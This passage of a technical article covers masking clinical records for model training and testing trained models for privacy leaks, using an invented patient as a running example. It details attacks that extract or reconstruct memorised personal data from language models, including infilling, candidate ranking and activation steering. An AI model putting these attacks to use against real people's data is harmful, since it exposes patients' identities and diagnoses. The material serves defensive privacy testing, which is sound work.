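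Even then, an outsider may be able to guess some surnames from the codes. The same surname always gets the same code, so the most frequent code in a surname column probably stands for the area's most common surname. The outsider can also ignore the codes and match records to people using the other columns. Culnane and colleagues thought that detailed census records could probably be re-identified this way, whatever was done to the names.

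### Keeping or breaking the links between records

Suppose Ruth Okafor's twelve notes all carry [NAME_7c1e09ab]. A model can now learn how her condition developed from one visit to the next, and a researcher can count her admissions. The code also helps an attacker. Her job as a ferry pilot may appear in only one note, but anyone who recognises her there can use the code to find the other eleven. If the detector misses her name even once and it appears next to the code, all twelve notes can be linked to her. Patient codes that stayed the same across records also helped to make IQVIA's records identifiable.

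If the hospital used a new random code for every mention of a patient, the attacker would have to identify the patient in each note separately. But the model could no longer link a patient's notes to each other, or even link a woman mentioned at the start of a note to her discharge at the end. No choice of code avoids this trade-off, because the attacker and the model rely on the same links.

The hospital can, however, limit which records the codes link. Using a different key for each project prevents two contractors from joining their files on the codes. If the key also changes with each note, the people within a note stay distinct but nobody can connect the notes by code. For the readmission table, an even better option is to use the codes to group each patient's rows, calculate "admissions in past year", and then delete the code column before training.

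In text, the codes have to stay in place, so a language model may memorise them as it would a name. An attacker who extracted a code would still need the key to identify the person.

### Surrogates, and how they hide a missed name

A surrogate is a realistic invented value:

> Joan Mercer, 61, retired ferry pilot from Stanbridge, patient no. 8820-146, seen 2 February 2024 with chest pain.

When a surrogate replaces a sensitive value, the text still looks like a clinical note, so the model trains on the kind of language it will process in use. Software usually shifts dates by a random number of days. Shifting all of a patient's dates by the same amount preserves the intervals between visits. However, surrogates add false facts to the training data, and a surrogate name may happen to belong to a real person.

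The main advantage of replacing names with realistic invented ones is that they help hide any real names the detector misses. A real "Okafor" is conspicuous among [NAME] tokens, but among invented names it looks like another invention. Clinical researchers call this "hiding in plain sight". It works poorly if the software always replaces a patient's name with the same surrogate. If a note contains eleven Mercers and one Okafor, all apparently the same patient, a reader can still tell which name is real.

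Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025), in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, tried changing the surrogate within the document. Their example is a note that mentions a patient called Sandy six times:

| Strategy | Replacements for the six mentions | Most repeats of one surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Sara, Sara, Sara, Sara, Sara, Sara | 6 |
| Random | Kim, Nisha, Cathy, Maria, Hannah, Lin | 1 |
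| Markov | Sara, Sara, Ann, Maria, Maria, Maria | 3 |

The random strategy replaces each detected name with a newly drawn surrogate. If the detector misses the real name "Sandy" twice, "Sandy" becomes the only name that occurs more than once, which reveals that it is real. The Markov strategy repeats the previous surrogate with probability one half and otherwise draws a new one. Some surrogates then occur several times, so a repeated real name can go unnoticed.

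Osborne and colleagues simulated detectors with different miss rates on 3,617 documents from 165 patients. When the detector missed 0.1% of critical identifiers, such as patient names and record numbers, 27.1% of documents leaked under the consistent strategy and 0.1% under the Markov strategy. At a 5% miss rate, 94.2% and 57.7% of documents leaked, respectively. (The abstract gives the second miss rate as 0.5%, apparently a misprint.) Leakage was so common because documents contained an average of 389 critical identifiers each.

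These numbers depend heavily on the definition of a leak. Under the consistent strategy, any miss counted as a leak, while under the other two, a document leaked only if it had more misses than occurrences of its most repeated surrogate. Nobody tried to pick out the real names, and the simulation scattered the misses at random. Real misses cluster, which can make a missed name more frequent than any surrogate.

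How well surrogates hide a miss also depends on who is looking. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* estimates the risk as a product:

$$\Pr(\text{leak}) \times \Pr(\text{attacker recognises it} \mid \text{leak}) \times \Pr(\text{attacker gets access}).$$

It puts the middle factor close to zero, because in two studies even clinicians reading their own patients' notes could rarely spot a real identifier. But Osborne and colleagues cite work suggesting that a machine-learning attack could expose two-thirds of the leaked identifiers. The attacker trains a detector similar to the hospital's and runs it on the released text. If it misses a name, the hospital's detector probably missed it too, which would make the name real.

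Poorly chosen surrogates can also help an attacker identify real names that were left in a note. Osborne and colleagues' *BRATsynthetic* software draws surrogate names from a public list, so an attacker can check which names in a note are missing from it. According to *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research*, Stanford's software matched surrogate names to a patient's gender but not to ethnicity. If most of the surrogates are English names, a real name the software missed, such as Okafor, may be easy to spot.

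Surrogates leave the rest of the text unchanged, and those details can still identify someone. Osborne and colleagues recount an experiment in which GPT-3 recognised the celebrities in 73% of short descriptions. After consistent surrogates replaced the identifiers, it recognised none with the original prompt but 69% with a reworded one. Celebrities are much easier for a language model to recognise than hospital patients, but "retired ferry pilot" could still identify a patient to someone who knows Alderwick.

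### Coarser values and k-anonymity

Generalisation replaces an exact value with a coarser one, and suppression blanks it out. In the note, "58" might become "in her fifties" and "retired ferry pilot" might become "retired transport worker". Both replacements are still true, which matters if a model is to learn medicine from them. Deußer and colleagues describe a method in which a language model proposes several truthful replacements of this kind. The method then simulates an attack on each and keeps the most informative one that resists it.

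In tables, generalisation is the usual way to reach k-anonymity, the rule that at least $k$ rows must share each combination of quasi-identifiers. Suppose the hospital reduces birth dates to decades, keeps only the first part of each postcode and suppresses sex:

| Original birth date, sex and postcode | Masked version | HIV status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September 1965, F, AW4 7QT (Ruth Okafor) | 1960s, *, AW4 | positive |
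| 19 January 1961, M, AW4 2LD | 1960s, *, AW4 | positive |
| 30 June 1968, F, AW4 9RB | 1960s, *, AW4 | positive |
| 11 April 1982, F, AW2 1HN | 1980s, *, AW2 | negative |
| 5 December 1987, M, AW2 6SG | 1980s, *, AW2 | negative |
| 23 August 1980, M, AW2 3PT | 1980s, *, AW2 | positive |

All six rows were unique before masking. Now they form two groups of three, so the table is 3-anonymous. A neighbour who knows Ruth Okafor's birth date, sex and postcode has only a one in three chance of picking her row. But the neighbour still learns her diagnosis, because everyone in Ruth's group is HIV-positive.

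A stricter rule, ℓ-diversity, requires at least ℓ different sensitive values in every group. Ruth's group fails it even for ℓ = 2, while the other group passes. The rule has a gap, since a group with 99 positive patients and one negative also passes for ℓ = 2. Another rule, t-closeness, requires the distribution of sensitive values in each group to lie within a distance $t$ of the distribution in the whole table. Here 67% of all patients are positive, compared with 100% in one group and 33% in the other. For a yes-or-no attribute, the distance is the difference in shares, so both groups are 0.33 away and the table fails for any $t$ below 0.33.

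The hospital could satisfy both rules by merging the groups, but then the table would record only that six people born between the 1960s and the 1980s live somewhere in AW.

In *Protecting Biomedical Data Against Attribute Disclosure*, Spengler and Prasser (2019) measured how much such rules reduce disclosure risk and how much detail they remove. They made two large US survey datasets 5-anonymous by age, sex and race, applied the stricter rules, and trained a classifier to guess each person's marital status or education from what was left. For education, where the answers were spread fairly evenly, ℓ-diversity reduced the risk considerably without coarsening the data much, and it often did better than newer, more complicated rules. For marital status, where a few answers dominated, no setting offered a better trade-off than deleting the column or leaving it alone. HIV status in a general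 hospital is far more lopsided than marital status, so the rules would probably work poorly there too. However, they measured usefulness by the level of detail in the data, and a model may not need all of that detail.

### Random noise

For numbers, the hospital can add a random amount to each value:

$$x' = x + \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

The noise $\eta$ follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, so a larger $\sigma$ adds more noise. With $\sigma = 5$ years, Ruth Okafor's age of 58 might become 63. In *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning through Data Obfuscation*, Zhang, He and Lee (2018) added noise with $\sigma = 75$, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, to a third of the pixels in training images. An attacker who had planted code to hide the images in the model then recovered pictures too noisy to identify easily, while the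 model lost up to 5% in accuracy.

Noise cancels out over repeated values. If Ruth's age appears in $n$ records with fresh noise each time, the average of the noisy ages has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For twelve records and $\sigma = 5$, that is 1.4 years. The hospital should therefore draw the noise once per patient and reuse it. This differs from pseudonyms, where reuse makes re-identification easier. Noise also does little to hide the average of a group, because it cancels out across the group's records. Zhang and colleagues instead inverted real records to make fake ones, which they added to the groups they wanted to hide.

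Yes-or-no values call for randomised response, a technique that survey researchers devised in the 1960s for embarrassing questions. The hospital keeps each patient's true HIV status with probability $p$, which must be above one half, and otherwise flips it. If $\pi$ is the true share of positive patients, the expected share in the masked column is

$$\lambda = p\pi + (1-p)(1-\pi),$$

and anyone who knows $p$ can estimate the true share as

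$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{\lambda - (1-p)}{2p-1}.$$

Suppose 2% of a hospital's patients are HIV-positive, and masking keeps each patient's recorded status with probability $p = 0.75$ and flips it otherwise. About 26% of the masked column will be positive, and correcting for the known flip rate recovers the original 2%. An outsider who sees "positive" in a patient's row learns only that the patient's chance of having HIV is about 5.8% instead of 2%, because nearly all the positives in the column are false.

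Unlike most kinds of masking, randomised response comes with a differential privacy guarantee. A patient whose true value is positive is at most $p/(1-p)$ times as likely to produce a given entry as one whose true value is negative. Setting that ratio equal to $e^\varepsilon$ gives $\varepsilon = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$ for $p = 0.75$. But the guarantee covers only this one column, and the drug in the next column would still reveal the true value. Randomised response suits common attributes in large tables, because its estimates are imprecise. With 10,000 patients, the 2% estimate has a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points, and a model will learn little from a column in which false positives outnumber true ones sixteen to one.

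Learned obfuscation goes further by training a neural network to distort records so that an adversary can't infer a chosen attribute.

### Rewriting by a language model

The methods so far change values that somebody has found. A language model can rewrite the whole note:

> A patient in late middle age, retired from a transport job, came in with chest pain. The patient has long-standing HIV and takes daily medication. A relative drove the patient in.

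This version keeps the medical facts, except for the name of the drug, and drops Daniel's alcohol treatment. There is no key for recovering the original. It is hard to tell whether a rewrite hides enough, so recent systems feed an adversary's guesses back to the rewriter, as in the loop that Krčo and colleagues tested. Many also add a judge that checks whether the meaning is preserved. The loop stops when the adversary has no more guesses or after a set number of rounds.

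In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), the adversary gives feedback by listing the exact words in the rewrite that still reveal each attribute and rating the severity from 1 to 5. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) also uses the adversary's attention weights, which indicate how much each word contributed to the guess.

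Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, trained a small model to do all three jobs. For each text it produces eight rewrites, and a frozen copy of the model scores them as adversary and judge. The privacy score is

$$r_p = 0.7\left(1 - \frac{\text{attributes guessed}}{\text{attributes targeted}}\right) + 0.3\,(1 - \text{average confidence of the guesses}).$$

The full reward is $0.9\,r_p + 0.1\,r_u$, where $r_u$ measures how readable the rewrite is, how well it preserves the original meaning and how free it is of invented content. A rewrite scores −1 if its $r_u$ is below 0.55 or if its length is less than half or more than twice that of the original. Training then increases the probability of rewrites that score above their group's average.

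Each of these rules blocks a shortcut. Without the length limit, the model produced nearly empty text, which leaks nothing. When the reward penalised only correct guesses, the model learned to reword clues just enough to mislead its own adversary, but a stronger attacker could still infer the sensitive value. The reward therefore penalises any confident guess, right or wrong.

Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh tested the result on 723 synthetic online comments, with the much larger model GLM-5 as the attacker:

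| Version of the text | Attributes inferred correctly | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0% | 1.00 |
| Azure, which redacts named entities | 61.0% | 0.95 |
| Adversarial rewriting with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.88 |
| *GRASP*, best balance | 26.0% | 0.82 |
| *GRASP*, most private | 19.5% | 0.68 |

As in *RAT-Bench*, redaction barely helped, because the comments mostly implied the eight attributes, which included age, gender and income, rather than stating them. How well redaction works also depends on the attribute. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that redaction with Azure cut correct guesses of location from 59% to 10% on Reddit-style question-and-answer texts, but cut correct guesses of gender only from 89% to 79%. Gender is harder to redact because it shows in pronouns and in what people choose to write about, whereas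 a detector can find place names.

The most private *GRASP* rewrites scored 0.42 on preserved meaning alone, a loss that would be hard to accept in a clinical note. Shen and colleagues try to avoid such losses by identifying what a text is for and removing only the clues it doesn't need for that purpose. On the Reddit-style texts, the attacker guessed correctly 35% of the time, compared with 37% after ordinary adversarial rewriting, and the text was much better. On a second dataset the text was again better, but the attacker guessed 41% of the attributes, compared with 33% after ordinary rewriting.

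None of this is a guarantee. A rewriter learns to hide particular attributes from a particular adversary, and Krčo and colleagues found that results got much worse when the list of attributes was wrong. *GRASP* hasn't been tested on health information. A rewriter can also introduce errors that a hospital would not want in its training data, such as changing "since 2011" to "recently diagnosed" in a patient's note.

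Using a commercial model would mean sending the unmasked notes to another company. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) avoids this by automatically tuning the prompts of medium-sized models that an organisation can run itself. *GRASP* also runs locally, at about 1% of the cost of GPT-4o, the model that generated its first training examples. But each round of criticism and rewriting takes about 14 seconds per comment, so five rounds on a million texts would take over two years on one machine processing them one at a time.

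### Matching the method to the data

The table assumes that the hospital masks every copy of a value. "Links" means the ability to tell from the replacement that two records concern the same person. An outsider may still connect records through facts that the method does not change.

| Method | Suitable data | Who could undo it | Links preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | columns or phrases the task doesn't need | nobody directly; context may reveal the value | none |
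| Single placeholder | text | as for deletion | none |
| Typed placeholder | text | as for deletion | none, or within a note if numbered |
| Keyed pseudonym | identifiers in tables and text | anyone with the key or the mapping table | wherever the same key applies |
| Consistent surrogate | text | anyone with the mapping table; a missed name may stand out | within a note, or across a patient's notes |
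| Random or Markov surrogate | text | anyone with a record of the replacements | none (random) or a few (Markov) |
| Generalisation and suppression | quasi-identifiers in tables; some text | nobody exactly; a uniform group reveals the sensitive value | only to a group |
| Gaussian noise | numbers | anyone who can average several noisy copies | few, unless the noisy value is distinctive and reused |
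| Randomised response | yes-or-no values and categories | nobody for a single value; proxies may reveal it | none |
| Language-model rewriting | free text | a stronger attacker may infer what remains | few, through distinctive facts that survive |

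## Testing whether the model gives up masked values

If masking removes every copy of Ruth Okafor's patient number, a model trained on the masked notes can produce it only by luck. In practice some copies survive, because the detector missed them or because an earlier version of the model trained on the raw notes. The hospital therefore has to attack the finished model as well as the masked data, and it must keep the original values to check whether the values it recovers are real.

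### Extraction by sampling

The simplest test assumes no knowledge of any record. The tester has the model generate a large amount of text from an empty prompt, runs a detector over the output to find names and numbers, and looks each one up in the original data. Lukas and colleagues ran 15,000 queries that generated 256 tokens each, about four million tokens in all. They drew each token at random from the 40 most likely candidates (top-k sampling) instead of always taking the most likely one (greedy decoding).

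Finding no leaks under greedy decoding is very weak evidence that a model does not leak. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found that top-k sampling could extract up to 800 times as many email addresses as greedy decoding did from the same prompts.

Sampling more text from a model finds more real names, but a larger share of the names are false. When Lukas and colleagues increased their sample from 500,000 tokens to four million, recall rose to 23% while precision fell from 50% to 30%. So the names a model produces most readily are also the most likely to be real.

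Sampling is an inefficient way to check on one particular patient, whose name might turn up once in a hundred million tokens. A shortcut is to take sentences that the model has already written, find each place where it put a person's name, and calculate how likely it was to write "Ruth Okafor" there instead. For a name $C$ and $m$ such places,

$$\text{extractability}(C) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Pr(C \mid S_j),$$

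where $S_j$ is the text before the $j$-th name. In the experiments the estimate tracked how often names really came out, although it gave low scores to a few names that did leak.

### Reconstruction from the surrounding text

The obvious way for an attacker who holds the masked note to restore a value is to give the model all the text before the gap and let it continue. This method ignores the text after the gap, so it gives the model no context for restoring Ruth Okafor's name, which comes at the very start of her note.

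The attack that Lukas and colleagues designed uses both sides:

1. Fill any other gaps in the passage with plausible words from a public language model.
2. Have the target model continue the text before the gap 64 times, and collect the names it produces.
3. Insert each of these candidates into the gap.
4. Keep the candidate that gives the whole passage the lowest perplexity.

On court cases, this recovered 18% of names, compared with 6% for continuing the text. Its weak point is the second step, producing the candidates. On Enron emails, the ranking picked the right name about 70% of the time when that name was among the candidates, but often it wasn't. An attacker who already has a list of candidates can skip the second step.

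*R.R* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found better candidates by giving the model the entire masked passage and asking it to repeat the passage with the gaps filled in. On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on court cases, this attack recovered 26% of masked values and the 2023 attack recovered 13%, so a test using only the older attack would have detected about half of that leakage.

The paper's conclusion that "scrubbed training data is not safe" is easy to misread, because the models in its experiments were trained on the original text and only the attacker's copy was redacted. The experiments show the danger of publishing redacted records alongside a model trained on the raw ones, which Furukawa and Oprea (2026) also describe in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*. An organisation that masks its data before training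 is much safer.

### Subtracting what a model could guess

Some correct answers don't show that anything leaked. Lukas and colleagues give the example of an email that greets [MASK] and praises the homepage johndoe.com. Any competent language model will fill in "John Doe". They therefore also ran each attack on the base model (the public model before fine-tuning) and discarded every value that it produced too. This can discard real leaks. If a court record mentions an Ohio resident named Jim Carrey, the test will miss the leak because the base model can already produce the actor's name.

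The base model can also improve the ranking. Let $L$ be a candidate's loss under the fine-tuned model and $L_r$ its loss under the base model. The relative change is

$$\frac{L - L_r}{L_r},$$

and the attacker picks the candidate for which it is most negative. Suppose the gap is Ruth Okafor's home town. "Dover" might have a loss of 2.0 under the base model and 1.8 after fine-tuning, a fall of 10%. "Alderwick" might go from 6.0 to 3.0, a fall of 50%. Ranking by loss alone would choose Dover, which is simply a likely place for a ferry pilot to live, whereas the relative change points to Alderwick.

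In practice the correction helped less than this example suggests. On one dataset Meng and colleagues got 1,689 values right with it and 1,627 without it, and the two lists differed somewhat. They eventually added a constant $b$ to $L_r$, which blends the two rankings. Most of their improvement over earlier attacks probably came from the better candidates.

A base model can't correct for guesses that rely on patterns learned in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a hospital's emails may teach a model that staff addresses have the form firstname.lastname, and the model can then guess the address of an employee who appears nowhere in the training data. The base model hasn't learned the hospital's format, so subtracting its answers leaves these guesses in the count. Testers can correct for them by running the same attack on comparable records, which the hospital must set aside before training starts.

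### The court-case experiment

Lukas and colleagues combined these tests in 2023, in what became the standard experiment on scrubbing and leakage. Their main dataset contained about 118,000 passages, averaging 88 tokens each, from judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. A detector found 16,133 different personal names in them, and at least 90% of these names occurred fewer than three times.

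They fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, in four versions. One trained on the raw text. Another trained on scrubbed text, in which two off-the-shelf detectors had replaced 21 types of entity with [MASK], including dates, organisations and plain numbers as well as names. A third trained on the raw text with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 8$, and the last combined scrubbing with DP-SGD. These are the results for the 774-million-parameter model:

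| | Raw | Scrubbed | DP-SGD | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction recall | 23% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Extraction precision | 30% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Reconstruction accuracy | 18% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Inference among 100 candidates | 70% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| Membership inference AUC | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Perplexity on unseen cases | 9 | 16 | 14 | 16 |

The inference row is the most informative for masking. An attacker who picks at random from 100 names is right 1% of the time, so the attack did no better than chance against the scrubbed model. Against the DP-SGD model, it was right eight times as often as chance. That leak is small if the attacker is a stranger with no list of candidates, but it could matter if an insurer wants to know which of 100 customers a record describes. With 500 candidates, the attack was still right 51% of the time on the raw model and 4% on the DP-SGD model.

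How often a name leaked was roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the training data. The raw model sometimes leaked names that occurred only once, but the DP-SGD models never did.

Leakage from raw text varies with the text and the model. The same model that leaked 23% of names from the court cases leaked 7% from Enron emails and 14% from reviews of health facilities. On the court cases, recall rose with model size, from 9% for the smallest GPT-2 tested to 23% for this one. Current models are far larger, so an organisation that fine-tunes one on raw text should not treat GPT-2's numbers as an upper limit.

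### How firm the zeros are

The scrubbed model's zeros cover only names that the detector can recognise, because Lukas and colleagues had no hand-labelled dataset large enough for training and used the same detector to scrub the text and to count leaks. If the detector doesn't recognise "Okafor" as a surname, the name stays in the training text and the model may memorise it. When the model later writes "Okafor", the detector misses it again and the leak isn't counted. The test would catch some misses, because a name that the detector overlooked in one sentence but found in another should still be on the list of known names. It can't catch names that the detector misses everywhere, and misses tend to cluster on unusual names.

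Lukas and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their leakage figures as a lower bound. They cite recall rates of 84% to 93% for a detector trained on hand-labelled court cases, and 77% for one without such training. If the scrubber missed 10% of names and the model leaked those at the raw model's rate of 23%, roughly 2.3% of all names would be recoverable, which is close to the 3% for DP-SGD. The true figure could well be lower, since names the detector misses may be rarer than average. Still, the experiment shows that scrubbing beats DP-SGD on extraction only for the names the detector finds, and leaves the
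comparison for all names unsettled.

A hospital can run a better test by searching the generated text for every name and number in its admissions table, because it doesn't need a detector to know who its patients are. This search still misses relatives such as Daniel, so the hospital also needs a sample of notes labelled by hand. It can also plant invented names in the training data and check whether the model generates them. Published work offers little help with the clinical case. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) measures leakage from a model trained on identified notes and leaves de-identified notes to future work.

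Whether a test finds any leaks also depends on how hard the tester tried. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) prompted seven models with 200 tokens of English web text that had preceded an email address, phone number or Twitter handle. They then repeated the attack in French, Italian, Spanish and German, using faithful translations that they could not find online. Llama 3.2 3B leaked 329 email addresses from the English prompts and 195 from the French ones. Leakage fell much more after translation in models trained mainly on English.

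Rewording the prompts weakened the attack more than translating them did. For email addresses and Twitter handles, paraphrased English prompts recovered only about a quarter to a third as many values as the original wording. A tester who writes new prompts about Ruth Okafor may therefore find nothing, while an attacker who has the exact wording of the masked note succeeds. The test should use the real text. If the model serves several languages, it should also use translations, because a filter developed using only English prompts may not stop prompts in other languages.

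Attackers can also extract personal information by changing a model's internal activations. In *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in these activations that make a model more likely to write personal information. Pushing the activations along such a direction made the model leak substantially more than existing prompt-based attacks did, and the researchers needed only text generated by the model itself to find the direction. The attack requires the model's weights, so a hospital that plans to release them should not rely on a test that only sends prompts.

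### What happens to the values that masking leaves behind

The court-case experiment compares a model that saw all the names with one that saw almost none. Real masking usually falls between these extremes, and whether one remaining value leaks depends on the others. Borkar and colleagues studied this by inserting Enron email addresses into Wikipedia passages, each address exactly once, and fine-tuning the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on the result. They saved the model after every 10% of training and attacked each saved version by prompting it with 25,000 short, random snippets of web text.

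The model did not output some addresses right after training on them, but did output them later, after it had trained on other people's addresses. In some settings this "assisted memorization" accounted for up to a third of what the model had memorised. It also occurred in Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 2B.

This happens largely because an address shares word fragments with later text. A language model reads an address as a string of tokens, so john.mccarthy@gmail.com may become "john", ".", "mc", "carthy", "@" and "gmail". Later text that contains some of the same tokens in the same order strengthens the links between them, which can be enough to make the model output the whole address.

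Borkar and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. They first took four such addresses and repeated the training that had exposed them, but with different text. On average, the addresses leaked in only 36% of the repeats, so longer training alone did not explain the leaks. Then they took all 177 addresses that had surfaced late, deleted the intervening passages that contained the names in those addresses, and trained again. All but 10 stopped leaking. A simple statistical model could also predict which of several addresses with the same first name would leak. Its most useful predictor was the number of adjacent token pairs that the address shared with the most recent training text.

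This is a problem for an organisation that starts masking partway through a model's training. Suppose the hospital trained on raw notes last year and continues this year with scrubbed ones. If the scrubber misses the surname Okafor in a few of the new notes, training on them could make the model reveal an email address from the old notes, even though last year's test found nothing. Each test has to look for values from every stage of training, and the scrubber should handle names and email addresses together, because a surname left in the text is also part of an email address.

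In another experiment, Borkar and colleagues trained ten models from the same starting point, the first with a tenth of the addresses, the next with two tenths and so on. Top-k sampling extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half of them and 283 from the model trained on all of them, about five times as many. Addresses in the first tenth also leaked more, up to about 7.5 times as often from the model trained on all the addresses as from the model trained on that tenth alone.

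This result is encouraging for masking, because a scrubber that removes most addresses should also make the ones it misses harder to extract. The experiment didn't test this directly, since it left addresses out altogether instead of replacing them with placeholders.

Removing only a few people's data, however, exposed other people's. Borkar and colleagues extracted all the addresses they could from a model, deleted them from the training data, and fine-tuned the base model again on the rest. The deleted addresses no longer came out, but others did that had not come out before. The same prompts produced nothing only after four rounds, and those rounds used greedy decoding, the weaker attack. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Chance variation between training runs doesn't explain this, because models retrained five times without deletions revealed fewer new addresses.

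The newly exposed addresses had unusually low perplexity in the original model, which suggests that they were already close to leaking. To repair a leaky model, a hospital therefore has to mask the whole category, not just the values that its test extracted, and then repeat the full test on the retrained model. The experiments covered only email addresses, so it is unknown how far this applies to names or patient numbers.

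### Memory or a good guess

Email addresses complicate all these tests because people often build them from their names. If a prompt mentions Ruth Okafor and the model answers with ruth.okafor@gmail.com, it may have memorised the address or guessed it correctly from her name. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that much of the reported leakage comes from such guesses.

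Their method measures how much of the answer the prompt already contains. For a prompt $p$ and a target value $s$, the cue score is

$$c(s,p) = \frac{\text{length of the longest string that } s \text{ and } p \text{ share}}{\text{length of } s},$$

after removing differences of format. If a note gives one of the hospital's numbers as 4471-905 and the target is 4471-902, the two share six digits out of seven and the score is 0.86. If the note says only "patient no.", the score is 0. The tester then reports the success rate separately for prompts whose score is below some threshold. A model that has really memorised a value should be able to produce it without much of a hint.

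Luo and colleagues applied this to three multilingual models in 32 languages, using names, email addresses and phone numbers from the models' public pretraining data. Given the 100 tokens before each value, the largest model completed 527 email addresses and 118 phone numbers correctly, about 1.1% and 0.2% of those tried. The average cue score was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for the rest. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. The success rate was close to zero in every language when the cue score was below 0.5.

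About 80% of the email addresses that the models correctly produced from a name alone were at gmail.com, and most followed the usual pattern of first name and surname. The models could also complete addresses that weren't in their training data when the cues were strong enough, which supports the view that they were guessing.

These results concern only pretraining. Luo and colleagues explicitly left out fine-tuning, which is the hospital's case. The cue test can also undercount memorisation. If the prompt contains Ruth Okafor's name, the test doesn't count ruth.okafor@gmail.com as memorised, even if the model did memorise it.

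Still, it is easy to add to any extraction test, and it helps decide how to respond to a leak. If a model produces Ruth Okafor's patient number without a cue, the scrubber missed a copy of the number, and the hospital should look for it. If the model guesses her email address from her name, masking her records more thoroughly won't help, because the guess didn't depend on them.

### Filling the gaps in a redacted record

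GPT-2 and Llama generate text from left to right, so an attacker has to work around their inability to use the words after a masked value. Diffusion language models learn by restoring randomly masked tokens anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides. They generate text by starting from masks and filling them in over many steps. A redacted record is therefore already in the form these models learned to complete.

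In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) fine-tuned two of these models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on 10,000 raw Enron emails. Their attacker has a copy of the emails with the sensitive values blanked out, perhaps because a court ordered the company to release one, and asks the model to fill in the blanks. The table gives the share of values that the models reproduced exactly.

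| Model | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B before fine-tuning | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| LLaDA-8B after fine-tuning | 40.5% | 28.9% |
| Dream-7B before fine-tuning | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Dream-7B after fine-tuning | 10.8% | 35.8% |

LLaDA's recovery rate for phone numbers rose to 41% when outputs with up to two wrong tokens counted as matches. An attacker can often correct a couple of digits by trying the alternatives.

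The low figures before fine-tuning show that the surrounding text alone revealed little. But a fine-tuned model could also learn a company's address format and guess addresses from it, so Wang and Asokan also attacked emails outside the training data. Given only the beginning and end of a snippet, LLaDA recovered 6.3% of the addresses from emails in its training data and 0.1% of those from other emails. For phone numbers, the figures were 4.6% and 0.05%. Nearly all of this leakage must therefore come from memorisation.

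They reported no such comparison for the stronger attack in the table, in which the attacker sees everything except the blanked-out value. The text around an Enron address often includes the person's name, so the model may have worked out some of the 40.5% from the name and the company's address format. The phone numbers are harder to explain this way, because a person's name doesn't reveal their number.

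Diffusion models don't necessarily leak more than ordinary language models. When the attacker supplied only the text before the gap, LLaDA leaked 16% of addresses, against 36% for Llama 2 7B, an ordinary model of similar size fine-tuned on the same emails. LLaDA leaked 40.5% when it was used to fill in the blanks, but Llama 2 leaked about 50% when the attacker sampled candidates and ranked them, as in the 2023 attack. A tester who used only the text before the gap would have wrongly concluded that LLaDA was much safer. LLaDA also leaked less when it filled in many tokens at once, which takes fewer steps and saves time.

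Wang and Asokan then trained the leaky LLaDA further on general instructions unrelated to Enron, as a developer might before releasing a chatbot. Afterwards it output fewer email addresses but about as many phone numbers. A hospital that has already trained a model on raw notes can't count on later training with clean data to erase them. The reliable course is to retrain from the base model on masked notes.

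## Testing whether the model reveals who was in the data

A model can pass every extraction test and still reveal that Ruth Okafor's record was in its training data. If all the records came from an HIV clinic, this would also reveal her diagnosis. A membership inference test measures this risk. It assumes that the attacker already has a copy of her record.

### How the test works

The attacker first has to learn how a model behaves on records it has trained on. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, proposed learning this from shadow models, which are imitations of the target that the attacker trains on data with known membership. They attacked models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services, and one of their datasets contained hospital discharges. Against the readmission model the attack would go like this:

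1. Collect admissions records that resemble the hospital's, perhaps from another hospital.
2. Train several shadow models on random subsets of them, using the same kind of model as the target.
3. Query each shadow model with records it trained on and records it did not, and label the outputs "member" or "non-member".
4. Train a classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart.
5. Query the target with Ruth Okafor's row and give the output to the classifier, which returns a score.
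6. Call her a member if the score is above a threshold.

One classifier judges every record by the same standard, which is a weakness. A model predicts a routine case confidently whether or not it trained on it, so the attack may mistake easy records for members. The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, corrects for this by judging each record separately. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, describe it as the state of the art for attackers who can afford enough shadow models, and they used 256. Some of these models train with Ruth's row and some without it. The attacker takes the probability $p$ that each model gives to the correct label and transforms it:

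$$\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

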